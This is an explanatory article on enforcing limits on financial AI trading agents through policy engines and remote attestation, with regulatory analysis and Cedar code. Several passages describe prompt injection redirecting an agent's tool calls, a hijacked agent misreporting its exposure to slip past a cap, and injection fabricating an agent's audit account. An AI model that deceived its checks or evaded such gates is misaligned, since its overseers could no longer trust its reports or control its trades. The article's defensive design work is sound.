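# Policy as code and remote attestation for enforcing limits on financial AI systems

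## Financial AI agents and the two controls

A financial AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, some of which move money, for example by buying and selling shares or paying by card. Whoever is responsible for such an agent will usually want to set operational limits on what it may do (such as which shares it may trade and how large its orders may be) or on which version of it may run. Two techniques from computer security can help. Policy as code turns a limit into a program that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. Remote attestation lets a remote party use hardware-signed evidence to check which software a machine is running.

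### From an instruction to a trade

A language model on its own only produces text. To trade, it needs a program that gives it a list of tools, detects its requests to use them, runs those requests and returns the results. Each request, known as a tool call, has a fixed form consisting of a function name and the values to run it with. Agents usually connect to brokers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services.

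*Trading with your agent*, a help page from the American broker Robinhood, lists ten tools. A customer might tell the agent to buy $100 of a certain share every time it falls 2% in a day, which is close to a sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent might call `get_equity_quotes` for the price, `get_portfolio` for the buying power, `review_equity_order` to simulate the order and return warnings, and then `place_equity_order`. The tool calls are exact, but the customer has not specified whether the 2% is measured from yesterday's close or today's high, so the model decides when it fills in the call. Robinhood (2026) warned at launch that agents can misinterpret instructions.

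The tool call produces an order, which the broker sends to a market. Execution, the trade itself, happens only when somebody takes the other side. That can take a while, happen in parts, or never happen, and the order stays open in the meantime.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, at first for shares only. The agent can spend only the money in a separate account that the customer opens for it, but it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's other accounts. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The company also announced an agent inside its own app, which was still "coming soon". By default, customers must approve each of that agent's trades manually, but they can switch this requirement off.

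Interactive Brokers announced a similar service, Autonomous Trading, on 21 October 2026. It works inside an "AI Partition", a compartment of the client's account that holds only the cash the client moves into it. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the agent may trade eligible shares and equity options there but may not borrow on margin, sell short or buy penny stocks. To qualify, clients must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in a mode where they approve every order. They can revoke the agent's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders.

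Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, a trade-press article from June 2026, sorts brokers' offerings into three tiers: read-only access, orders that a human approves, and autonomous trading. Limits matter most in the autonomous tier, where no person sees an order before it is sent.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit outside it

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, for example "Never place an order above $1 million." The model generates its next output from this instruction and everything else it has been given, such as the customer's goal, price data, news articles and the results of earlier tool calls. The instruction therefore makes a breach less likely but cannot rule one out. The model may make a mistake when converting a number of shares into dollars. An attacker may also plant instructions in a document that the agent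 will read, a technique known as prompt injection. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, note that such text can hijack an agent's planning and redirect its tool calls.

The same limit can be put in a separate program that sits between the agent and the broker. The program receives the tool call, multiplies quantity by price, compares the result with 1,000,000 and either passes the order on or stops it. The calculation doesn't use the model's reasoning, so the program applies the limit in the same way even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

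*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared a reminder in the prompt with a program that checks orders, using a simulated market. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, acted as a market maker, offering to buy and to sell at the same time. Each session lasted 720 simulated seconds, and once a minute the model received the state of the market and returned its orders. In some sessions the model self-matched, meaning its account traded with itself because a new order met one of its own older ones. With no control in place, this happened in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct in the prompt reduced that to 2 of 30, and a gate, a program that checked each order before it reached the market, reduced it to 0 of 30.

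The gate was certain to produce zero self-matches, because it rejects any order that would trade against the account's own. Sonnet kept proposing such orders, and the gate stopped 16 of them. The experiment shows that the control held while the agent's conduct remained faulty. The reminder did help Sonnet, but for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which rarely self-matched anyway, it reduced trading with no detectable benefit. The gate also cut Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly through a different rule that limited how many price levels the agent could quote at once. These results come from a preprint that tested two models in a simulator, and the fault it studied differs from breaching a size cap. Still, a gate would be just as certain to enforce any rule that a program can compute from the order and facts already available to it.

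*Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation for the FinAgent Orchestration software project, describes a working version of the same arrangement. The software links a language model to a live account. It reads the portfolio, prompts the model for orders, runs each order through a risk gate and sends those that pass to the broker for review. Even then, it places no orders unless the server's operator has turned on execution, a setting that is off by default and can't be changed from the user interface.

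The brokers' own products contain both kinds of limit, which are easy to confuse. The cash in an AI Partition is an external limit because the agent cannot spend more than the partition holds, whatever its prompt contains. Interactive Brokers also suggests instructions that clients can give the AI in ordinary language, such as trimming any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8%. Nothing in the broker's description indicates that its own systems check these instructions, so a client who relies on the 10% limit is relying on the model to follow it.

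An external limit also applies only to actions that pass through it. Interactive Brokers warns that clients who link "browser-based and similar agents" give them full control of the account, without controls or limits. This is probably because an agent using the website with the client's own login looks like the client to the broker, so its actions don't go through the partition.

### What each control does

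Policy as code is the general form of the separate program. People write the rules in a machine-readable language, keep every version and test them like any other software. A policy engine takes the proposed action and relevant facts, such as current holdings, and returns allow or deny. An enforcement point holds the order until the engine responds and blocks it if the response is deny. Ordinary access control determines only whether a user may use the order tool at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "action control" for authority that a system checks at the moment of action. The system has to check a size limit at that moment because the same permitted tool can place harmless or ruinous orders.

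However, whoever operates the machine running the policy engine could replace the engine or change the model behind the agent, and the broker would see only orders with valid credentials. The broker Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents its customers connect. Adding more software to the same machine does not solve this problem because, as Forough and colleagues point out, anyone with enough privilege beneath the software, such as a cloud provider's administrator, can get around software-only defences. Remote attestation addresses the problem and has three building blocks.

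A cryptographic hash is a short value that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A party that holds the hash of an approved policy file can therefore tell whether another copy is identical without comparing the two line by line. In attestation, the hash of the software or configuration on a machine is called its measurement, and the value that the approved software should produce is called the reference value. A match shows only that the files are identical, so a flawed policy will also match if it was the one approved.

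To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the message has been changed since it was signed. A valid signature does not guarantee that the message is true, because if the operator of a machine held the private key, the operator could sign a false measurement.

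The key therefore has to be kept where the operator cannot use it, such as in a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-isolated part of a processor or virtual machine, designed so that the host operator cannot read or change its memory. The hardware takes the measurement and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier, the party or service that checks such evidence, compares it with the reference values. The relying party, here the broker, then decides whether to accept orders. Researchers have broken such hardware, however, and protecting one component does not protect the rest of the agent. Forough and colleagues judge several of the hardware parts mature enough for targeted use, but found no broadly established framework that combines them to protect a whole agent.

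### A running example

The following case is illustrative, and its figures are invented. An AI agent trades shares for a fund. The fund has set these limits:

- no single order above $1 million;
- total exposure of at most $5 million, where exposure means the market value of positions held plus open orders that could still be filled;
- only shares on a permitted list;
- only one approved build, meaning one particular combination of model, prompt, tools and policy.

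Current exposure is $4.2 million, which leaves room for $800,000 more. At this level, a purchase would reach the exposure cap before the order cap. The table shows the answers to the two questions for five possible purchases, each considered separately from a starting exposure of $4.2 million.

| Proposed purchase | Is this action allowed? | Is the approved software running? |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 of a permitted share | Yes: exposure would be $4.9 million | Yes |
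| $900,000 of a permitted share | No: exposure would be $5.1 million | Yes |
| $1.2 million of a permitted share | No: over both caps | Yes |
| $300,000 of a share not on the list | No | Yes |
| $300,000 of a permitted share, after someone has edited the prompt | Yes: exposure would be $4.5 million | No |

Attestation alone would allow the forbidden $1.2 million order, because the agent proposing it runs the approved build and its measurement matches. The edited agent's $300,000 order would pass the policy checks, since it breaks no limit on size or shares. But the fund tested and approved a different prompt, and an agent with a careless prompt can lose a lot of money through small, permitted trades.

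A worse edit would change the policy file itself, setting the order cap to $10 million and the exposure cap to $50 million. The policy engine would then work as designed and allow the $1.2 million order, because it has no independent standard for detecting that its rules have changed. The broker could detect the change if the measurement covers the policy file and the broker knows the reference value.

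### Machine-verifiable, in three senses

A claim is machine-verifiable if another party's program can check it without taking the operator's word. A signed measurement can qualify, as long as the broker trusts the hardware and the reference value. A letter from the fund saying that its agent observes a $1 million cap does not qualify, and neither does an ordinary log file, since the fund could have rewritten it. People tend to use the same word for three different claims, and what the broker has verified depends on which claim it checked.

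One claim is that a given version of the policy returned "allow" for a given order and set of facts. If the fund keeps a decision record, a signed or tamper-evident entry with the order, the policy version, the facts and the outcome, a checker can run the policy again and see whether it gets the same answer. Rerunning the policy doesn't detect errors in the recorded facts. If the record gives exposure as $4.2 million when the true figure was $4.6 million, the $700,000 purchase will still verify as correctly allowed, even though it took the fund to $5.3 million, over its limit.

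Attestation supports another claim, that only the approved build of the decision-making software was running. This matters even when every decision record checks out, because a tampered program could write flawless records for some orders and send others with no record.

The last claim is that the rule was right. Both techniques can succeed while the limit fails because the rule was wrong. In an example from Nandi and colleagues, a per-order gate rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) but accepts six orders of 10 lots at the same price, because it checks each order separately. Genuine, unaltered software made all seven decisions and applied the rule correctly each time, but the rule's writer wanted to limit the total. Adding a cap on the total fixes this. Programs can help find such mistakes by testing a policy against stated properties, but people still have to decide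 which properties to test. A fund and its broker are not entirely free in that choice, because financial regulation requires some of the limits.

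## What financial rules require the limits to do

Regulators required automatic checks on orders long before language models could place them. The main American rule dates from 2010, and its European counterpart followed a few years later. Both cover computer-generated orders, so they apply to brokers and trading firms even when an AI agent makes the decisions, although neither mentions such agents.

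### The American market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with "market access". This mainly means access to an exchange or alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers) as a member or subscriber, according to Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. The broker must check every order that goes there under its name, including orders that a customer's software generates.

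Before the rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives an example of how fast this could go wrong. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at about $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

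Each of those orders is worth only $6,000, so the running example's $1 million order cap would allow all of them. But the fund's exposure starts at $4.2 million, so its exposure cap would allow 133 purchases and refuse the next, a little over a tenth of a second after the fault began.

The rule requires both types of check. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the agency's staff and is not law, summarises the financial ones. The broker must set total credit or capital thresholds in advance for each customer and for itself, and block orders that exceed them. "Credit" generally refers to customers' trading and "capital" to the broker's own. The broker must also block erroneous orders by rejecting those outside appropriate price or size parameters, individually or over a short period, and those that look like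 duplicates.

The rule leaves the amounts to the broker. SEC staff expect the broker to use reasonable business judgement, base each customer's threshold on factors such as the customer's finances and trading patterns, and be able to show why it chose that figure. A program can apply a threshold of $5 million, but someone has to choose that figure and justify it.

The broker needs regulatory checks as well as financial ones. It must stop orders for securities that it or the customer is restricted from trading, and orders that break any legal requirement that applies before entry. It must also limit access to the trading systems to authorised people and give surveillance staff immediate reports of trades.

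These checks must be automated whenever an electronic system helps to execute the trade. The staff accept manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket. An order that an AI agent places through a tool call can never qualify for manual checks. In practice, American brokers must already run something close to a policy engine at an enforcement point, though the rule doesn't use either term or specify a language for writing the checks.

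The rule has gaps that matter for agents. It covers only securities on exchanges and alternative trading systems, so it does not apply when an agent trades futures or sends payments. It also does not apply to a broker that reaches the exchange only through another broker, because the duty belongs to the broker with market access. The rule requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", which does not guarantee that they will stop every bad order.

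### The European rule on algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. The directive it supplements defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that sets those values for an investment firm would fit this definition. A private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no duties under RTS 6, because the customer is not an investment firm.

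Article 15 requires firms to run pre-trade checks, including price collars, which block or cancel orders priced outside a set range, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages sent to a market. Firms also need a throttle on repeated executions. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also set market and credit risk limits, and they must count every order they send towards their limits immediately.

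Article 8, on controlled deployment, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a new algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The fund's caps in the running example would partly meet this requirement, but they do not limit the number of orders or venues.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, Article 5 requires it to set out its development and testing methods and to get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. The firm must also record what changed in each material change, when, who made it and who approved it. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it.

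These duties are harder to apply to an AI agent than to a conventional algorithm. The firm's own code largely determines how a conventional algorithm behaves, so a change in behaviour usually begins with a change in that code. An agent can start trading differently because someone has rewritten a sentence of its prompt or because the supplier has replaced the model with a newer version. The regulation doesn't specify whether either counts as a "material change" or a "substantial update". A cautious firm would treat both as such, but it would need to know that the model had changed, which is difficult if the supplier runs the model on its own machines and doesn't announce every revision.

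Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The *MiFID II MiFIR market structures Q&A* (2017) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says that the article does not oblige firms to connect all their systems to a single button, though they must still be able to cancel the orders. An AI agent could respond to the cancellations by placing its orders again, so a kill switch for an agent also has to block new orders. The Bank of England has considered this need in its work on kill switches.

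The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the regulation when it left the EU. That copy, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook and has the same article numbers as the EU version. The FCA last updated its chapter on trading systems on 23 October 2025. Amendments to one copy no longer carry over to the other, so a firm that trades in both the UK and the EU has to check both copies.

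### Which duties a program can decide

The American and European duties fall into four kinds, and policy as code suits some of them much better than others.

| Kind of duty | American example | European example | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on one order | Price and size parameters | Price collars, maximum value and volume | Yes, from the order and a current price |
| Bounds on totals | Credit and capital thresholds | Market and credit risk limits, message limits | Yes, if the record of positions and orders is complete and current |
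| Conduct rules that turn on intent | Bans on market manipulation | Surveillance for market manipulation (Article 13) | No, but it can detect outward signs |
| Testing and changing software | Yearly review of the controls | Authorised deployment, review of material changes | Only whether the required approval exists |

Limits on a single order are the easiest to check, because a program needs only the order and a recent market price. Limits on totals involve equally simple arithmetic, but the program also needs data on the account's holdings, its open orders and any other order going through at the same moment. SEC staff say that a broker using separate checking systems for several exchanges has to coordinate them. Otherwise each system could check only its own share of the orders, and together they could approve a total that is too high.

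Conduct rules pose a different problem because some depend on intention. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give a false impression of demand. Suppose an agent offers to buy $500,000 of a share and withdraws the offer two seconds later. This is legal if the agent withdrew because of a news report, but may well be illegal if the purpose was to push the price up. The orders and their timestamps could be identical in both cases, so no program can tell them apart from the order alone. It is also unclear what "intention" means for a language model, or whose intention counts.

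A firm can avoid part of this difficulty by writing a stricter rule that doesn't mention intent, such as the ban on self-matching in Nandi and colleagues' simulation. Such a rule will catch some innocent orders and miss other forms of manipulation, so firms still need post-trade surveillance. Both legal systems reflect this. The American rule limits the pre-trade block to legal requirements that apply before an order is entered, and RTS 6 requires a separate automated system to detect manipulation.

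Where rules cover software testing and changes, a program can check that the build now running is the one a designated person approved, but it cannot determine whether the testing was adequate or a change was material. Remote attestation could help with this check by measuring which version is on the machine, since the firm's change record shows only which version somebody approved. Mismatches between the approved and running versions have caused serious losses, most famously at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

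### Could a customer's attested check replace the broker's?

For several reasons, Rule 15c3-5 as it stands requires the fund's American broker to check orders that the fund's policy engine has already checked. This would apply even if the fund ran the engine in a trusted execution environment and gave the broker fresh attestation evidence throughout the day, and the broker had read the policy, agreed with every limit in it and verified that nothing had changed.

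The rule requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff take this to mean that the broker can monitor the controls directly and that only the broker can adjust them in real time. Suppose the broker learns during the trading day that the fund is in financial trouble, and decides to cut the fund's exposure limit from $5 million to $2 million. If the limit is set in the fund's engine, the broker could use attestation to confirm quite reliably that the old limit was still in force, but would have to ask the fund to install a new policy to change it.

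The rule does let a broker allocate some controls to a customer, but the exception is narrow:

- The customer must itself be a registered broker-dealer, which a fund normally is not.
- The broker may hand over only specific regulatory controls, so the credit threshold and the checks for erroneous orders always stay with it.
- The customer must be better placed to apply the control because it is closer to the ultimate client and its trading information. According to the staff, it must also not be trading for its own account.
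- The two sides need a written contract that follows a thorough review, and the broker remains ultimately responsible for whether the controls work.

The fund fails the first condition. Even if it were a broker-dealer, its two dollar caps would fail the second.

A broker may use checking tools from an outside supplier, including an exchange, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. SEC staff say that the agency will look at the substance of the relationship, so a fund could not meet this requirement by setting up a nominally separate company to write its policy engine. The broker must also investigate the tool itself and may not rely only on what the supplier says about it. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, faults some firms for using vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, and others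 for losing exclusive control by letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds.

The best argument for the attested check is that it answers one of the SEC's original complaints. In 2010 the agency was worried that some brokers "simply rely on assurances from their customers" that controls existed, and signed evidence from hardware is much better than an assurance. But the SEC also considered controls outside the broker's exclusive control inadequate, with limited exceptions, and better evidence does not address that complaint. Replacing the broker's check would require an amendment to the rule or an exemption, which the SEC can grant by order.

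European law leads to the same result where a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market. Article 20 of RTS 6 requires the clients' orders to always pass through pre-trade controls that the firm sets and controls, separate from the clients' own.

A more promising arrangement might be for the broker, or an independent supplier working for it, to write the policy engine and keep the sole power to change its limits, while the engine runs on a machine at the fund's premises to save time. Attestation would let the broker check that the fund had not tampered with the engine. The case for this arrangement is an inference from the staff's 2014 answers about third-party tools, which they wrote without such a design in mind, so a broker would be wise to ask the SEC first.

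The fund still has good reason to run its own check, because only that check covers its accounts at every broker. If it trades through two brokers and each allows it $5 million of exposure, it could reach $10 million without either broker seeing a breach.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

The American and European rules were designed for trading algorithms, whereas *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published on 3 July 2026, was written for AI agents that make payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or settle insurance claims. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, produced it with banks and technology companies. MAS calls the framework "industry-developed" in its announcement, which is reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards*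 (2026). Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, counts eight industry members among the writers, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

Institutions may adapt or ignore the framework, despite MAS's involvement. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the framework is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future guidance.

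SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Each proposed action has a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four components that use this record. The first, agent identity, ties the action to an agent in a register. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which may come from law, company policy or a customer's mandate. The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and selects one of four outcomes, and the audit log keeps a tamper-evident, append-only record of the decision.

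The four outcomes are deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. Suppose the fund adopted SAFR and added a rule that a person must approve any order above $500,000. If exposure stood at $4.2 million before each order, the engine would auto-execute a $300,000 purchase of a permitted share and escalate a $700,000 one. It would deny a $900,000 purchase because that would exceed the exposure cap. "Observe" lets an action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, which might suit a small order in a permitted share that the agent had never bought.

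This is recognisably policy as code. The controls repository holds the policy, the disposition engine is the policy engine and the audit log contains the decision records. An important difference is that some of the controls are not deterministic. According to Boksic, SAFR separates generic controls such as exposure limits, which are deterministic, from controls specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence, which often give only a probability. The engine also weighs factors such as how reversible and how unusual the action is. Rerunning the policy on a decision record will reproduce the result of an exposure limit, but it may not reproduce a score for evidence quality, especially if another language model produces the score.

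The envelope also has a weakness, because part of it is the agent's own account of the tools it called and the checks it made. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection attack could fabricate a consistent account. He suggests comparing the account with an independent record of the traffic. His employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the suggestion is sound. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways institutions can install SAFR. In one, the agent itself produces the record before each action, and in the other, a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway seems the safer basis for a limit on size or exposure because it at least receives the order that the agent actually sent.

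How much the identity check adds depends on what the register contains. If it holds only a credential for each agent, the agent with the edited prompt from the running example would pass, because it still has the right credential. That agent would fail if the register also held a reference value for the approved build and the institution required attestation evidence to match it. The published summaries of SAFR describe a check against the agent's registry entry but do not mention measuring its software.

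### What other authorities say about agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system and proposes standards, put forward "sound practices" for AI in June 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. It proposed boundaries on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. A policy engine could enforce both. The practices are not binding, and the FSB was collecting comments on them until 22 July.

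The Business Times opinion piece *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have already blocked or restricted outside AI agents' access to bank accounts. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has urged people not to give agents their account details. MAS is also planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that agents can eventually carry out transactions securely. According to the article, banks can see little of who these agents are or what mandates they have. Attestation could show a bank which software is making a request, but the bank would still need separate proof of what the customer had authorised.

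So far, regulators have come much closer to policy as code than to attestation. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 require automatic checks before an order reaches the market, and SAFR describes a full system for them, but the two binding rules leave the design of the checks to firms. A firm that wants to express its duties as code therefore has to translate them itself, starting with what a phrase like "appropriate threshold" should mean for each account. Neither binding rule requires remote attestation or gives a firm any legal credit for using it.

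## Writing a limit as code and checking that the code is right

Checking most of the limits in the running example only requires comparing two numbers, so each takes only a few lines of code. Making sure the code matches what the fund meant is harder, because a phrase such as "total exposure of at most $5 million" has several reasonable readings, and whoever translates it into code has to pick one.

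### What the engine receives and returns

Suppose the agent asks to buy 12,000 shares at $50. The enforcement point holds the order, multiplies quantity by price, looks up the fund's exposure and sends the policy engine a structured request:

```
principal: Agent::"fund-agent"
action:    Action::"buy"
resource:  Share::"XYZ"
context:   { order_value: 600000, exposure: 4200000 }
```

In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request includes the principal (whoever wants to act), the resource (what they want to act on), and the context (any other facts the rules need). According to the Cedar documentation, a program sends the request to the engine, then performs the operation if the request is authorised or returns an error if it is not.

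The agent chooses which shares to trade and how many, but the exposure figure must come from a source the agent can't write to, such as the fund's own position records. Otherwise an agent that miscounted or was hijacked could get past the exposure cap by reporting an exposure of zero.

The engine can return reasons along with the decision. Cedar lists any errors and the policies that determined the result. This information is useful for both the decision record and the agent. An agent that knows its order hit the exposure cap can try a smaller one, but without a reason it may send the same order again.

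### Rego and Cedar

Rego, the language of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), is probably the best-known alternative to Cedar. It builds on Datalog, a logic language for querying data, according to an introduction to Rego by the security company Snyk.

Rego and Cedar behave differently when no rule applies. According to Open Policy Agent's *policy language*, a Rego rule gives a name (such as `allow`) a value if certain conditions hold. If a condition fails, or the request lacks a field that the condition needs, `allow` has no value, which is different from being false, and the program that sent the request has to handle that case. *Rego Keyword*, a reference page from the software company Styra, shows that adding the line `default allow := false` solves this. People writing Rego have to remember to add the line, whereas Cedar's engine automatically denies every request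 that no policy permits.

Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids, and a single matching "forbid" overrides any number of matching "permits". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that each policy is evaluated independently of the others. A compliance officer could therefore ban trading in one share by adding one policy, without reading the rest. Rego has no such precedence, so the author has to write it into the rules. Rego also treats two rules named `allow` as alternatives. If a colleague adds a second one and leaves out the restricted-list check, the new rule can allow an order for a restricted share even though the old rule doesn't.

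Rego can express more than Cedar. A Rego policy can search nested data, so the fund could give it a list of positions and open orders and have it add up the exposure. Cedar has no loops, so another program has to calculate the sum and pass it in as a single number. Cedar's restrictions make it easier for a program to analyze how a policy would handle every request it could receive, and AWS's *Cedar overview* lists support for automated analysis among the language's features. That kind of analysis should be harder for Rego, which has fewer restrictions, although ordinary testing works equally well for both.

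The choice of language may matter less than whether the rules are complete. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared a set of logical rules, a conventional hand-written program and a language model, giving each the same facts about agents' tool calls. With the full policy, all three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but performance fell substantially when the researchers removed some of the rules. This was a small test, however.

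### The running example in Cedar

The fund's limits on purchases could look like this:

```
// Permit a purchase only if the share is on the list
// and both dollar limits hold.
@id("purchase-within-limits")
permit (
    principal == Agent::"fund-agent",
    action == Action::"buy",
    resource in ShareList::"permitted"
)
when {
    context.order_value <= 1000000 &&
    context.exposure + context.order_value <= 5000000
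};

// State the exposure cap again as a prohibition,
// so that a refusal names it.
@id("exposure-cap")
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"buy",
    resource
)
when {
    context.exposure + context.order_value > 5000000
};
```

The $600,000 order for a permitted share is under the order cap and brings exposure to $4.8 million. It satisfies the `permit` policy and doesn't trigger the `forbid` policy, so the engine allows it. An order for 18,000 shares at the same price is worth $900,000, which is still under the order cap but brings exposure to $5.1 million. The engine denies the order and returns `exposure-cap` as the reason.

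Without the second policy, the engine would still refuse the $900,000 order, because the order fails the first. But the refusal would come from the absence of a permit, and in that case Cedar returns an empty list of determining policies. Neither the agent nor an auditor could tell from that list which limit the order had broken.

Permitting everything and writing each limit as a prohibition is a shortcut that can let through orders over the limit, because of how Cedar handles errors. Suppose the position database is down and the request arrives without an exposure figure. The prohibition produces an error because it can't add a missing number. Cedar's security documentation warns that the engine ignores a policy that produces an error, and a comment in the source code of version 4.11.0 describes the result as if the policy did not exist. Without the exposure cap, the general permit would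 let the $900,000 order through.

In the version above, the missing figure makes both policies fail, so nothing permits the order and the engine refuses it. Cedar is fail-closed for this limit only because the limit is also a condition of the permit. Authors can catch many such mistakes earlier by validating their policies against a schema, which declares the facts each kind of request contains.

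The example has two other gaps. It does not check that a request came from the approved build, because the request contains no evidence of which software produced it. It also has no policy permitting the action "sell", so a fund that used it unchanged could buy shares but not sell them.

### Where the wording leaves room

The running example counts open orders towards exposure. A fund rulebook that says only "total exposure of at most $5 million" does not specify whether to count them, so two careful programmers could write different code from it. The table gives four such choices, each with invented figures.

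| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do open orders count? The fund holds $3.7 million of shares, has $500,000 of open purchase orders and wants to buy $900,000 more. | Yes: exposure would be $5.1 million, over the cap | No: exposure would be $4.6 million, within the cap |
| Is exposure gross or net? Another fund owns $3 million of shares, has sold $1.2 million short and wants to buy $900,000 more. | Gross: $5.1 million, over the cap | Net: $2.7 million, within the cap |
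| Which price sets the order's value? The order is for 19,500 shares, the last trade was at $50 and the agent will pay up to $52. | Last trade: $975,000, within the order cap | Highest price it will pay: $1.014 million, over the order cap |
| Which exchange rate applies to a €900,000 order? | Yesterday's, at $1.10: $990,000, within the order cap | The current one, at $1.12: $1.008 million, over the order cap |

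A fund's exposure can also rise without anyone placing an order. If the fund holds $4.2 million of shares and their prices rise by 20%, its exposure becomes $5.04 million. A policy engine that checks orders can stop the fund from buying more, but the limit's wording leaves unclear whether the fund also has to sell.

Even people who write about this problem write ambiguous limits. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), which proposes checking financial agents with mathematical proofs, gives this sample rule: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." If the firm starts the day with $10 million and the rule applies to each trade, an agent could make ten $1 million purchases and spend everything. If the rule applies to the day's total, the agent must stop after one. It is also unclear whether "available" capital shrinks as the agent spends it.

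In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how much such a choice can matter. Their program, also called NOMOS, turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests under a written policy. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. If each change needs its own "yes", an agent without any external check broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes. For the same agent behavior, the figure is 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together.

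They also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 159 sampled calls against the same clauses that their checking program used. The model and the program disagreed on 77 of them. In 43 cases they interpreted a clause differently, mostly this confirmation clause. The model had the facts wrong in 30, the program was wrong in three, and one remained unresolved.

### Translation by a language model

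A large firm may have hundreds of written rules, and turning them into code by hand is slow. A language model can draft the code much faster. It does this before the agent starts work, so people can review the code. The engine that later makes the decisions doesn't need a language model.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) presents a system that drafts Cedar policies. The system first generates a schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes policies from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written rules. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect, and the model can retry up to three times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the code matches the prose.

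Mondl and colleagues tested the system on agents that work with medical records. Another team had written an 88-rule policy for these agents and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the same policy into Cedar, added some rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the other team's software, and replayed recordings of the agents through the resulting policies. In recordings where the hand-coded rules had been active, the Cedar policies blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded rules did.

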